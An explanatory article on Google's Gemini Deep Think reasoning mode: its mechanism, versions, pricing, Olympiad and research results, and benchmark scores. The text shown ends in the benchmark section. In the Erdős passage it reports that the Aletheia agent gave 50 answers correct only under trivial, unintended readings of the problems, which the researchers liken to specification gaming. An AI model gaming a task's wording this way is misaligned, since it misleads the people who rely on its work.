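# Gemini Deep Think, 2025–2026: Google's parallel-reasoning mode, its results and its safety tests

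## What Deep Think is and how its versions differ

Deep Think is a mode of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. When a user switches it on, Gemini works along several lines of reasoning at once, and for longer than usual, before it gives a single answer. Google previewed the mode in May 2025. That July, a version reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. Google released versions to paying subscribers in August 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. Each version runs on an ordinary Gemini model, called its base model, which may be 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. The versions are therefore rather different systems, and a result for one does not necessarily apply to the next.

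### One chain of thought or several

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Early chatbots started writing the answer to a hard question immediately, whereas a reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes many thousands of tokens long. The model may use it to try a method, check a step, or switch to another method. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. The working uses inference compute, the computation used to answer questions rather than to train the model.

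In a single chain of thought, every step builds on the text before it, so a misread condition near the start can spoil everything that follows. The model can backtrack, but the failed attempt stays in its context. Parallel thinking starts several lines of reasoning from the same question, so an error in one need not affect the others. This takes more total computation, but the waiting time need not rise in proportion, because the lines can run at the same time on different chips. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the model as exploring and combining several possible solutions instead of following one linear chain.

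Gemini 2.5 also has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which is easy to confuse with parallel thinking. The model sends each token through only some of its parameters, which saves computation. It does this whether or not Deep Think is on, and the "experts" are not separate lines of reasoning.

### What Google has disclosed

Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the announcement of the August 2025 release, gives the fullest description of the mechanism. Gemini generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and can revise or combine them before answering. Google also gave the model more thinking time and developed reinforcement learning techniques that encourage it to use these longer reasoning paths. This training makes Deep Think more than a wrapper that runs an unchanged 2.5 Pro several times and picks one of the answers.

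Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a document describing the model, its test results and its known risks, gives some detail about the training material. Google used data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, and gave the model "access to" a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. "Access to" could mean that the model learned from the solutions or that it could look them up while answering, but the card lists the corpus under training data, which favours the first reading. Luong and Lockhart describe the same ingredients for the IMO version, and add that the team included general hints on how to approach IMO problems in the model's instructions.

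The most concrete account of Deep Think's parallel reasoning comes from a programming contest. In September 2025, an advanced version of 2.5 Deep Think attempted the problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the university championship. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) report that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then revised the solutions based on all the attempts. Google also mentions "iterative rounds of reasoning" in its *Release notes* (2025) for the December version. Together, these descriptions suggest a loop of proposing, comparing and revising, rather than just a vote at the end. But this is an inference, and the contest system differed from the version in the subscribers' app, which Lin and Cheng call "lightweight".

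Google has not published the algorithm. Its announcements, release notes and help pages don't explain how many lines of reasoning run in parallel, how they exchange information, or how the mode merges them or chooses among them. Later documents don't explain this either. *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, a Google help page from October 2026, describes the mode only as "maximum parallel reasoning". Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the mode or tell how much of its advantage comes from the parallel lines, how much from longer thinking and how much from the extra training.

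### Why parallel attempts help, and when they don't

Simple probability shows why the general approach is attractive. What follows is an illustration of parallel attempts in general and not of Google's method.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is about 76% for four attempts and about 94% for eight, but going from eight to sixteen adds less than six percentage points. Parallel attempts help much less when the problem is nearly out of the model's reach. With p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is only about 8%.

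The 94% is the chance that at least one of the eight attempts is correct. The user gets one answer, so the system still has to pick out a correct attempt. If it picks at random, the success rate falls back to 30%. Voting works well when wrong attempts scatter over many different answers. But if every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the correct answer needs at least five of the eight votes to win, which happens about 6% of the time with p = 0.3. The same eight attempts can therefore give a success rate anywhere from about 6% to 94%, depending on how the system chooses.

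Programs can be judged largely by running tests, which is presumably why the contest agents ran them. Written mathematics is harder to check. Google DeepMind's 2024 IMO system relied on experts to translate problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof. Luong and Lockhart report that the 2025 version worked in ordinary language from start to finish, so its arguments had to be judged without a formal checker.

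The other weak point is the assumption that the lines of reasoning are independent. They all come from one model trained on one set of data, so they will tend to share its blind spots. Suppose every attempt fails on half of all problems because of a shared blind spot, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 on the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but eight attempts include a success only about 50% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that figure above 50%.

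In 2025, MathArena, a site that tests models on recent mathematics contests, used a "best of 32" method, in which the model writes 32 solutions and only the one selected as best counts. Google's model card compares MathArena's best-of-32 results for 2.5 Pro on the 2025 IMO problems with single answers from Deep Think, which scored nearly twice as high. Each Deep Think answer already draws on several parallel lines of reasoning, so this is not a comparison of one attempt against 32. Still, sampling the base model many times and picking one answer evidently does not account for all of Deep Think's advantage. The rest might come from better selection, the exchange of ideas between lines, or the additional training, but the comparison cannot separate these.

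The formula above also doesn't apply to Deep Think when its lines of reasoning exchange ideas, because it assumes that each attempt is independent. Two partial solutions may combine into a complete one, making the system do better than the formula predicts. A persuasive mistake may also spread from one line to the others.

### The versions, May 2025 to February 2026

| Version | Date | Base model | Who could use it |
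|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 20 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trusted testers |
| IMO version | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with further training | A small group of mathematicians and academics, from August |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Subscribers to Google AI Ultra |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 4 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Subscribers to Google AI Ultra |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think (at first "Gemini 3 Deep Think") | 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, and selected users of the programming interface |

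Google previewed Deep Think at I/O, its annual developer conference, according to TechTarget. In August, Google called the version it released a significant improvement on what it had announced at the conference.

People most often confuse the two Deep Think systems from summer 2025. The IMO version takes hours to work through a complex mathematics problem, and Google shared it with a small group of researchers but did not sell it. Subscribers got a faster variation, which reached bronze level on the same IMO problems in Google's internal evaluation. Willison (2025) records the launch message from Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who announced that the model behind the IMO gold was now in the app, then added a "quick correction" that it was a variation, faster and more suited to daily use.

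Access to the August version required Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive consumer plan, at $250 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out powerful creative problem-solving AI model Deep Think* (2025). Subscribers switched the mode on in the prompt bar with 2.5 Pro selected, and it could run code and search the web on its own. Google promised only "a fixed set of prompts a day". InfoQ (2025) says early users on Reddit reported a limit of five, later doubled to ten. Techzine also gives ten, with a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 192,000 tokens. The model card lists one million tokens, so the app offered subscribers about a fifth of the model's maximum.

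Some of the Reddit users guessed from the tight limit that each question used about as much computing power as running many Gemini Pro models in parallel. The limits were still far apart in April 2026, when Google allowed Ultra subscribers up to 500 prompts a day with 3.1 Pro and up to 10 with Deep Think. The gap suggests that Deep Think needs a lot of computing power, but it can't show how much, because companies also set limits based on demand and what they want to sell.

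Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025, again only to Ultra subscribers. It was still undergoing safety testing in November, according to Android Central's *Everything Google added to the Gemini app in November*. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits its benchmark results to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once, and describes it as building on the 2.5 variants that had competed in the two contests. Answers generally took a few minutes, compared with hours for the IMO version.

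Google has used two names for the February 2026 upgrade. It announced the upgrade in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* as a "major upgrade" to the existing mode and named no new base model. Google DeepMind's later product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the mode as running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and dates its results February 2026. So the upgrade replaced the base model as well as whatever Google changed in the mode itself. Any improvement between December and February combines the effects of both, and the product page doesn't help separate them because the Gemini model it compares with Deep Think is the older 3 Pro.

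In February, Google also offered access through the Gemini API for the first time, which lets other companies' software call the model. Selected researchers, engineers and enterprises could use it, but they had to apply. Google had talked in August 2025 of giving trusted testers this access within weeks. In the app, the upgrade remained an Ultra feature, and Google's *Release notes* (2026) again gave the usual wait as a few minutes. As of May 2026, work and school accounts had it only in the top tier, with the same limit of ten prompts a day.

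### Access at the end of 2026

On 17 May 2026 Google began replacing fixed daily limits in the app with an allowance based on computing use. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly ceiling. How much of it a prompt uses depends on the prompt's complexity, the features involved and the length of the chat. Google says Deep Think is one of the features that use it up faster but gives no rate, so subscribers cannot work out in advance how many Deep Think questions their plan allows.

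The larger change came in October, when Google added Deep Think to AI Pro, a much cheaper plan. Li (2026) reported the addition on 3 October in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*, and Google's help page on the October changes confirms that both AI Pro and AI Ultra include Deep Think. The same page describes a separate setting for low, medium or high effort on each ordinary model, so Google evidently treats Deep Think as something other than the highest effort level.

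AI Pro cost $19.99 a month in early December 2026, according to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, while Ultra cost $99.99 or $199.99 depending on the usage allowance. The lowest monthly price for access to Deep Think had fallen about 92% from $250 in August 2025. The two Ultra plans have usage limits 5 and 20 times that of AI Pro.

It is unclear which base model these subscribers now get. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a model from Google's new generation in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The plans page lists three Gemini 4 models but not Deep Think. This omission is weak evidence that Google has withdrawn the mode, since one passage on the page still calls 3.1 Pro the company's leading model. The October help page includes Deep Think but doesn't name its base model. Gemini 3.1 Deep Think remains the latest version for which Google's product and help pages identify a base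 model.

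## Results judged by experts: the Mathematical Olympiad and research work

The IMO sets six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for three problems each day. Contestants must prove their answers, and each proof earns up to seven points. In July 2025 an advanced version of Deep Think took the same exam. It worked from the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. It had no external tools, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they apply to students. Luong and Lockhart report that five of the six solutions were perfect, earning 35 of 42 points.

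Deep Think's score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad was exactly the cutoff for gold. One point fewer would have meant silver, although VentureBeat describes the score as "comfortably exceeding" the threshold. On Problem 6, the hardest, the model started from an incorrect hypothesis and never recovered. Only five students solved that problem.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. They worked in formal languages, so experts had to translate for them, and they took two to three days. The 2025 system was much faster, but people had to check its proofs by reading them.

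Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. Outsiders have only Google's account of the time limit, the lack of tools and how the team arrived at the submitted answers.

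OpenAI had announced the same score a few days earlier, also for five solved problems. It had arranged for three former IMO gold medallists to grade its proofs outside the official process. Nothing in particular suggests that they marked generously, but the score was exactly at the cutoff, so one point fewer would have put it below.

### Hints and worked solutions

Google gave the IMO version of Deep Think hints and curated solutions. The objection is that this might have prepared the system for one exam, so its gold medal might be weak evidence of how Deep Think performs on other problems. The help was hardly cheating, since human contestants also study past solutions and learn standard tricks.

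Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher, replied that a Deep Think system without access to IMO problems or IMO-specific instructions could still win gold with the same score. The Decoder only paraphrases his statement and does not say who graded that system's proofs or whether it had trained on the rest of the mathematics corpus. His reply addresses the complaint about exam tips better than the complaint about specialised training.

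Better evidence came from outside Google. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Huang and Yang, who built a loop of solving and checking around ordinary models. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each reached gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems. Huang and Yang ran their test after the contest, so it is weaker evidence than a sealed exam would be. Still, it suggests that the base model already had much of the necessary ability, and that Google's hints and extra training were one of several ways to bring it out.

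### The released versions on the same exam

Google later reported scores on the 2025 problems for two versions that subscribers could use.

| System | Score | Points out of 42 | How Google or others obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO version, July 2025 | 83.3% | 35 | Official grading of one submission |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 13.3 | MathArena, best of 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 60.7% | 25.5 | Single answers |
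| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.3% | 6 | Method not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, February 2026 | 81.5% | 34.2 | Method not stated |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.4% | 30 | Method not stated |

The IMO awards only whole points, so scores of 25.5 and 34.2 must be averages over several attempts. For the August version, Google says it averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks and counted the first answer in each IMO trial. That version's average was well inside the bronze range.

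Google calls the February result gold-medal level, but the average of 34.2 points is below the cutoff of 35. The average also does not show how often the system would have won gold. For example, four attempts averaging 34.25 points would produce the published 81.5%. Three would have earned gold if the scores were 35, 35, 35 and 32, but only one if they were 34, 34, 34 and 35. Google DeepMind does not publish the individual scores.

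The ordinary models' scores in the table may not be comparable. Gemini 3 Pro scores much lower than the older 2.5 Pro, but it is hard to believe that it is the weaker model. The 2.5 Pro score comes from picking the best of 32 solutions, and the Gemini 3 Pro score may well not. Switching on Deep Think appeared to add 29 percentage points in August and 67 in February, but we can't infer much from this about whether the mode itself improved between those dates.

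Scores are harder to interpret once the problems and solutions are public. The August version had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, six months before the contest, which makes ordinary memorisation unlikely. Google has given no such assurance for the February score. Feng and colleagues used a related version from January 2026, whose knowledge cutoff was also before the 2025 contest. It solved Problem 6 with a very large amount of computation and no internet access, but they decline to call the problem strictly unseen because it had been public for six months. Developers can also adjust a system until it does well on a known exam without training it on the answers. The later scores help show how close the product has come to the contest system, but they aren't new Olympiad results.

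In a separate experiment on inference compute, Feng and colleagues gave two versions of Deep Think 30 Olympiad-style problems, the advanced part of a set called IMO-ProofBench. They ran each problem once at each level of computation, without tools, and human experts graded the proofs. Accuracy rose substantially as computation increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. The January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version with about a hundredth of the computation, and Luong and Mirrokni (2026) report in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that its best score was about 90%. The team had already used the problem set to prepare for the 2025 IMO, so it was not entirely new.

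### The programming final and the 2026 Olympiad

In September 2025, an updated version of the IMO system reached gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Lin and Cheng reported that it solved ten of the twelve problems. The contest grades programs by running them on test cases, which requires much less judgement than grading an IMO proof. The system's agents could also test their own programs, so the result is good evidence of what a team of agents can do with tools, but weaker evidence of unaided reasoning.

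After the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind said it planned to return "in search of a perfect score", according to VentureBeat. In July 2026, the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Both results are higher than the 35 points Deep Think scored in 2025. Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) describes the two companies as the first to announce results and says others might follow. Neither article gives a 2026 result for Google, and it is unclear whether Google entered that year.

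### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

An Olympiad problem has a known solution of a few pages that needs only school mathematics, which isn't guaranteed for research problems. Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent that runs on Deep Think, to work on research problems. Its generator proposes a solution. A verifier then checks for flaws and either accepts the solution, sends it to a reviser for small repairs, or has the generator start again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the attempts run out. Aletheia can also search the web and report that it has failed.

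Its largest public test used the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left many hundreds of conjectures. Thomas Bloom keeps a database of them and marks which remain open. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open, and mathematicians reviewed its answers (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

| Stage | Number |
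|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that graders could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

Of the answers that passed the verifier, 137 had fundamental flaws, more than two-thirds of those the graders could reach a verdict on. Another 50 of Aletheia's answers were correct only under an interpretation of the problem that Erdős plainly did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Feng and colleagues compare this to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose. The graders had to check about fifty answers for each new result.

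Most of the 13 good answers were not new either. Five pointed to published solutions, and four reproduced solutions that the team later found in the literature. The abstract of the Erdős study lists five new results, after one reclassification, and the later overview paper lists four. One of the rediscovered solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they were answering a question from Erdős. The team concluded that many of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper on its own.

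People posed the problems, sorted the answers, searched the literature and repaired small errors. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem that the team could not find, and it gave the wrong exponents. The published proof uses a similar theorem from 1998 instead. Kevin Barreto, a member of the team, formalised the solution to problem 1051 in Lean, so its correctness no longer depends on a human reading of the proof.

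### One of the four solutions

Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, with no four on a common circle. The question is whether, for large n, at least one point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia answered no and gave a counterexample.

For a whole number m of at least 10, the construction places points at 3^k and −3^k on the vertical axis and at 2^k and −2^k on the horizontal axis, for each whole number k from 10 to m + 9. Each axis then holds 2m points, so there are n = 4m points in total.

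No four of these points lie on a circle. A circle meets a line at most twice, so a circle through four of them would pass through exactly two on each axis. The product of the two horizontal coordinates would then equal the product of the two vertical ones, by a standard theorem of geometry (the power of a point). Ignoring signs, one product is a power of 2 and the other a power of 3, and those are never equal here.

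From any point on the vertical axis, the 2m points on the horizontal axis form mirror-image pairs. Both points in a pair are equally far away, so these points give only m distances. The other 2m − 1 points on the vertical axis add at most 2m − 1 more, for a total of at most 3m − 1, which is less than three-quarters of n. The same count works from the horizontal axis, so no point has close to n different distances to the others.

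The published proof also shows that distances between points on the same axis never equal distances between points on different axes. This step takes up much of the argument, but the bound doesn't need it, because any overlap would only lower the count.

The idea is neat but elementary, and Google's team rates its novelty as negligible. Erdős had called the conjecture perhaps too optimistic. He also posed a harder version in which no three points lie on a line, which this construction doesn't settle because it puts all the points on two lines. Aletheia tried that version and got it wrong. The team left the failed part out of the published solution and counts the problem as partly solved.

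### Problems chosen by outsiders

FirstProof, in February 2026, was a fairer trial in one respect, because Google did not choose the problems. Eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research that had been solved but whose proofs were unpublished, and gave AI developers about a week to answer them. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers pasted the questions in unchanged, ran Aletheia on two base models and emailed the answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

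Both runs answered the same six questions and returned nothing for the other four. By majority verdict, one run got four right and the other five. Taking the better answer to each question gives the headline figure of six out of ten, but choosing it took human expertise. The experts agreed on five of the six. On Problem 8, five of seven accepted the proof and two found it too sketchy. They disagreed over how much detail a publishable proof needs, though none of them found an outright error.

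These rates are far better than those in the Erdős study. Both the agent and its base models had improved, but FirstProof also consisted entirely of questions that someone had already answered. The grading was less independent than the questions, since Google's team recruited the experts who did it, and some had part-time ties to the company.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an outside survey from November, lists Aletheia's work under small research results, separate from a later group of "publishable and important" ones. The field had also advanced by then. In August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with proofs that a computer could check.

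### How much of this is Deep Think?

Aletheia adds a separate verifier, a reviser and web search to Deep Think, so Deep Think alone may not account for its successes. To test this, Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered properly. With the same base model and about twice the computation, Deep Think solved eight. It also succeeded on prompts from three of five research papers. The comparison favours Aletheia because the team picked problems that Aletheia had already solved and did not look for ones that only Deep Think could solve.

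The amount of work done by people varied widely across those papers. One concerns eigenweights, constants in arithmetic geometry that three mathematicians had worked out for some examples but not in general. A person made three requests, one for each family of cases, and Aletheia supplied all the mathematics. Deep Think alone failed on all three. In another paper, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo took a strategy and several key ideas from Aletheia and worked out the rigorous proof themselves. Two more were mainly human projects in which the AI improved some parts. Google's team claims that these papers are of publishable quality but not that any is a major advance, and says that the AI made no autonomous progress on most of the research problems the team tried. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), another survey, notes that the public archive of Aletheia's work includes, and identifies, two outputs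 that Aletheia did not produce.

### Work with scientists

In much of the other research, scientists worked through problems in conversation with Deep Think. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes collaborations in computer science, economics and physics, mostly with an internal version of Deep Think that had extra rounds of checking. Luong and Mirrokni count 18 research problems. The scientists broke problems into parts, corrected mistakes and suggested strategies, and the model rarely solved a deep problem in one attempt.

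Some of these results are easy to trust, however many failed attempts preceded them. A 2015 paper conjectured that, for a certain kind of data stream, copying an arriving item is always worth less than moving the original. Deep Think found a counterexample with three items, which anyone in the field can check. It also found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which allows a small chance of failure. The researchers had told the model to write a review, attack its own findings and then refine them.

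The Erdős study's four new solutions are less impressive given that they came from 700 attempts, which also produced 137 confident wrong answers. There is no comparable count of problems that made no progress for the 18 collaborations, so their successes can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Google's two best-known examples from the February 2026 release are harder to assess. In one, Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, used Deep Think to review a technical paper related to high-energy physics, and it found a subtle logical flaw that peer reviewers had missed. Google names neither the paper nor the flaw. It also doesn't say how many false alarms Deep Think raised, which matters as much in a reviewing tool as finding real flaws, because an expert has to spend time checking each one.

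The Wang Lab at Duke University used Deep Think to design a recipe for growing thin crystal films that might serve as semiconductor materials. Google says the recipe produces films larger than 100 micrometres, a target that was hard to reach with earlier methods. Its account does not include measurements from those methods, the number of recipes tried or any evidence that another laboratory has repeated the growth.

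## Benchmark scores: abstract puzzles, academic questions and science exams

Google has promoted Deep Think mainly with benchmark scores. Because a benchmark gives every model the same questions, the scores make it easier to separate the effect of the mode from that of the underlying model, but only if the reader combines figures from several Google documents.

### How an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle works

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, the grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and the solver has to produce the exact output.

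In a made-up example, every input grid contains several grey shapes with holes. In the outputs, shapes with one hole turn red and shapes with two holes turn blue. The test grid has new grey shapes in new places, and the solver must colour them correctly. Most people would see this rule in a few seconds. A language model receives the grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, so it first has to find the shapes and holes in the numbers. Real puzzles are often harder because several rules apply at once or the rule changes with the context. For example, the shapes might change colour only when they touch the edge.

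The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 members of the public. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* says the foundation kept a puzzle for its test sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts, the same number a model gets. The foundation's human score of 100% therefore means that at least two people solved each puzzle, though not necessarily the same two. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates that the average participant would score 53% or lower on the puzzles used to rank AI systems.

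Those 120 puzzles are not public. To verify a score, ARC Prize runs the model on them itself, once. By default the model cannot run code or search the web, and the foundation discloses any exceptions. Because it has to send the puzzles to the developer's servers, it requires the developer to agree to keep no data, but it acknowledges that some leakage is still possible. The foundation discloses its donations from AI companies and says they do not influence testing. A panel of academics reviews its methods but not each result.

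This is much better than a company marking its own answers. It can't show whether the company trained its model on similar puzzles, though.

### From 45.1% to 84.6%

In December 2025, Doshi reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 "with code execution". Ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, against 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Google's model card as transcribed in Kellogg's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025). The 45.1% may have been provisional. ARC Prize (2025) had tested Deep Think by the time it published its review of the year, but the review named Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%, as the top verified commercial model. ARC Prize labels some results "preview", meaning unofficial and possibly incomplete, which would explain why it didn't put Deep Think first.

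The February upgrade scored 84.6%, and this time Google described the result as verified. Google DeepMind's comparison table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.8%, GPT-5.2 at 52.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1%. Going by that table, Deep Think adds more than 53 percentage points to Gemini's score.

Most of the 53.5-point gain came with a new base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the upgraded mode runs on. Google released that model a week after the upgrade, and its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), gives its verified score as 77.1%. The base model therefore accounts for 46 of the points and the mode for 7.5. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the commentator Zvi, concludes with some hesitation that most of the gains were available from 3.1 Pro without Deep Think.

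The 7.5-point gap is nine of the 120 puzzles, and each system had only one run. How much of the gap could be luck depends on which puzzles each system solved. If Deep Think solved everything 3.1 Pro solved and nine more, luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck is more plausible if Deep Think solved 15 puzzles that 3.1 Pro missed and missed six that 3.1 Pro solved, because two equally good systems would split those 21 puzzles at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The mode probably helps on these puzzles, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

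### What nine more puzzles cost

ARC Prize reports a cost with each score because, it argues, a system with unlimited resources could solve the puzzles by brute force. Deep Think cost about $13.62 per puzzle in the February test. That is about 14 times the cost of 3.1 Pro, which was $0.96 per puzzle according to an ARC Prize announcement that Zvi quotes.

That comes to about $1,634 versus $115 for all 120 puzzles. The extra $1,519 or so produced nine more correct answers, at about $169 each.

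Deep Think's price is the less certain of the two. The foundation calculates costs from public retail prices, and in February Google offered Deep Think to outside software only through an early-access programme. According to a note in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, some costs are provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, and Deep Think's may well be one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched at the same price as 3 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead*. If the Deep Think estimate used that price, the ratio of 14 mostly reflects how much more text Deep Think generated.

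ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The foundation notes that higher reasoning settings tend to use more tokens even when a problem doesn't need them. A mode that uses this many tokens on an easy puzzle is a poor default, so it makes sense to let users choose when to turn it on.

Poetiq, an AI company, also raised Gemini's score by spending more on each question. It built a loop around the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly improves an answer using feedback. The loop raised the verified score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, which works out to about $131 for each extra puzzle solved. Google reported 45.1% for Deep Think on the same base model. Poetiq built its loop for a particular kind of task, whereas Deep Think has to handle whatever subscribers ask. Still, the result suggests that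 outsiders could already get much of this kind of benefit in 2025 by paying for more computation.

For $13.62, a user could run 3.1 Pro about 14 times on the same puzzle and choose among the answers. That would be the fairest comparison with Deep Think, but Google's tables don't include it for ARC-AGI-2. Google did account for cost in its cybersecurity tests, where Deep Think did considerably worse than 3.1 Pro alone.

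### Deep Think against its own base models

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions from many fields. It is the only test other than the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad on which Google has published scores for all three released versions of Deep Think. The table below compares these and other scores with those of the corresponding base model. The last column shows the gain as a share of the questions the base model got wrong.

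| Version and benchmark | Deep Think | Base model | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5 Deep Think and 2.5 Pro** | | | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.8% | 21.6% | 13.2 | 17% |
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 99.2% | 88.0% | 11.2 | 93% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 | 52% |
| **3 Deep Think and 3 Pro** | | | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 41.0% | 37.5% | 3.5 | 6% |
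| ARC-AGI-2 | 45.1% | 31.1% | 14.0 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.8% | 91.9% | 1.9 | 23% |
| **3.1 Deep Think and 3.1 Pro** | | | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 48.4% | 44.4% | 4.0 | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code | 53.4% | 51.4% | 2.0 | 4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | 77.1% | 7.5 | 33% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.5% | 80.5% | 1.0 | 5% |

Deep Think added 13.2 points to the score on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025, 3.5 in December and 4.0 in February 2026. The gain may have shrunk because the ordinary models now do more of the useful reasoning by themselves. Another possible reason is that many of the remaining questions depend on obscure facts, and thinking for longer doesn't usually help a model that doesn't know them.

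The ARC-AGI-2 figures are harder to interpret. Deep Think's gain halved in points, but 3.1 Pro left far fewer puzzles unsolved, and Deep Think eliminated a larger share of the errors than the December version did. The comparison is also uneven because the December score involved code execution, which the foundation normally leaves out of its tests. The evidence for a shrinking gain therefore comes mostly from one benchmark.

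Each new base model outscored the previous version of Deep Think wherever the table allows the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro beat 2.5 Deep Think on Humanity's Last Exam, and 3.1 Pro beat 3 Deep Think on the same exam, on ARC-AGI-2 and on GPQA Diamond, where 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. Both base models arrived within four months of the Deep Think version they beat. On these tests, Deep Think gave subscribers early access, at a high price, to roughly the performance of the next base model.

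Tools also raised scores more than Deep Think did on Humanity's Last Exam. 3.1 Pro gained 7.0 points from web search and code execution, compared with 4.0 from switching on Deep Think. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13.1 points from tools and reached 53.1%, against 53.4% for Deep Think. That lead is about eight of the exam's 2,500 questions, which is too small to be meaningful.

The gain was almost as small on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, charts and other images. Deep Think scored 81.5%, compared with 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google chose for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than 3 Pro. Perhaps several lines of reasoning don't help much when they all start from the same misreading of an image.

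### Science exams and programming contests

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Deep Think's lead of 1.9 points over Gemini 3 Pro is about four questions. Scores above 90% leave little room to tell strong models apart, and Google did not include the test in its February table for Deep Think.

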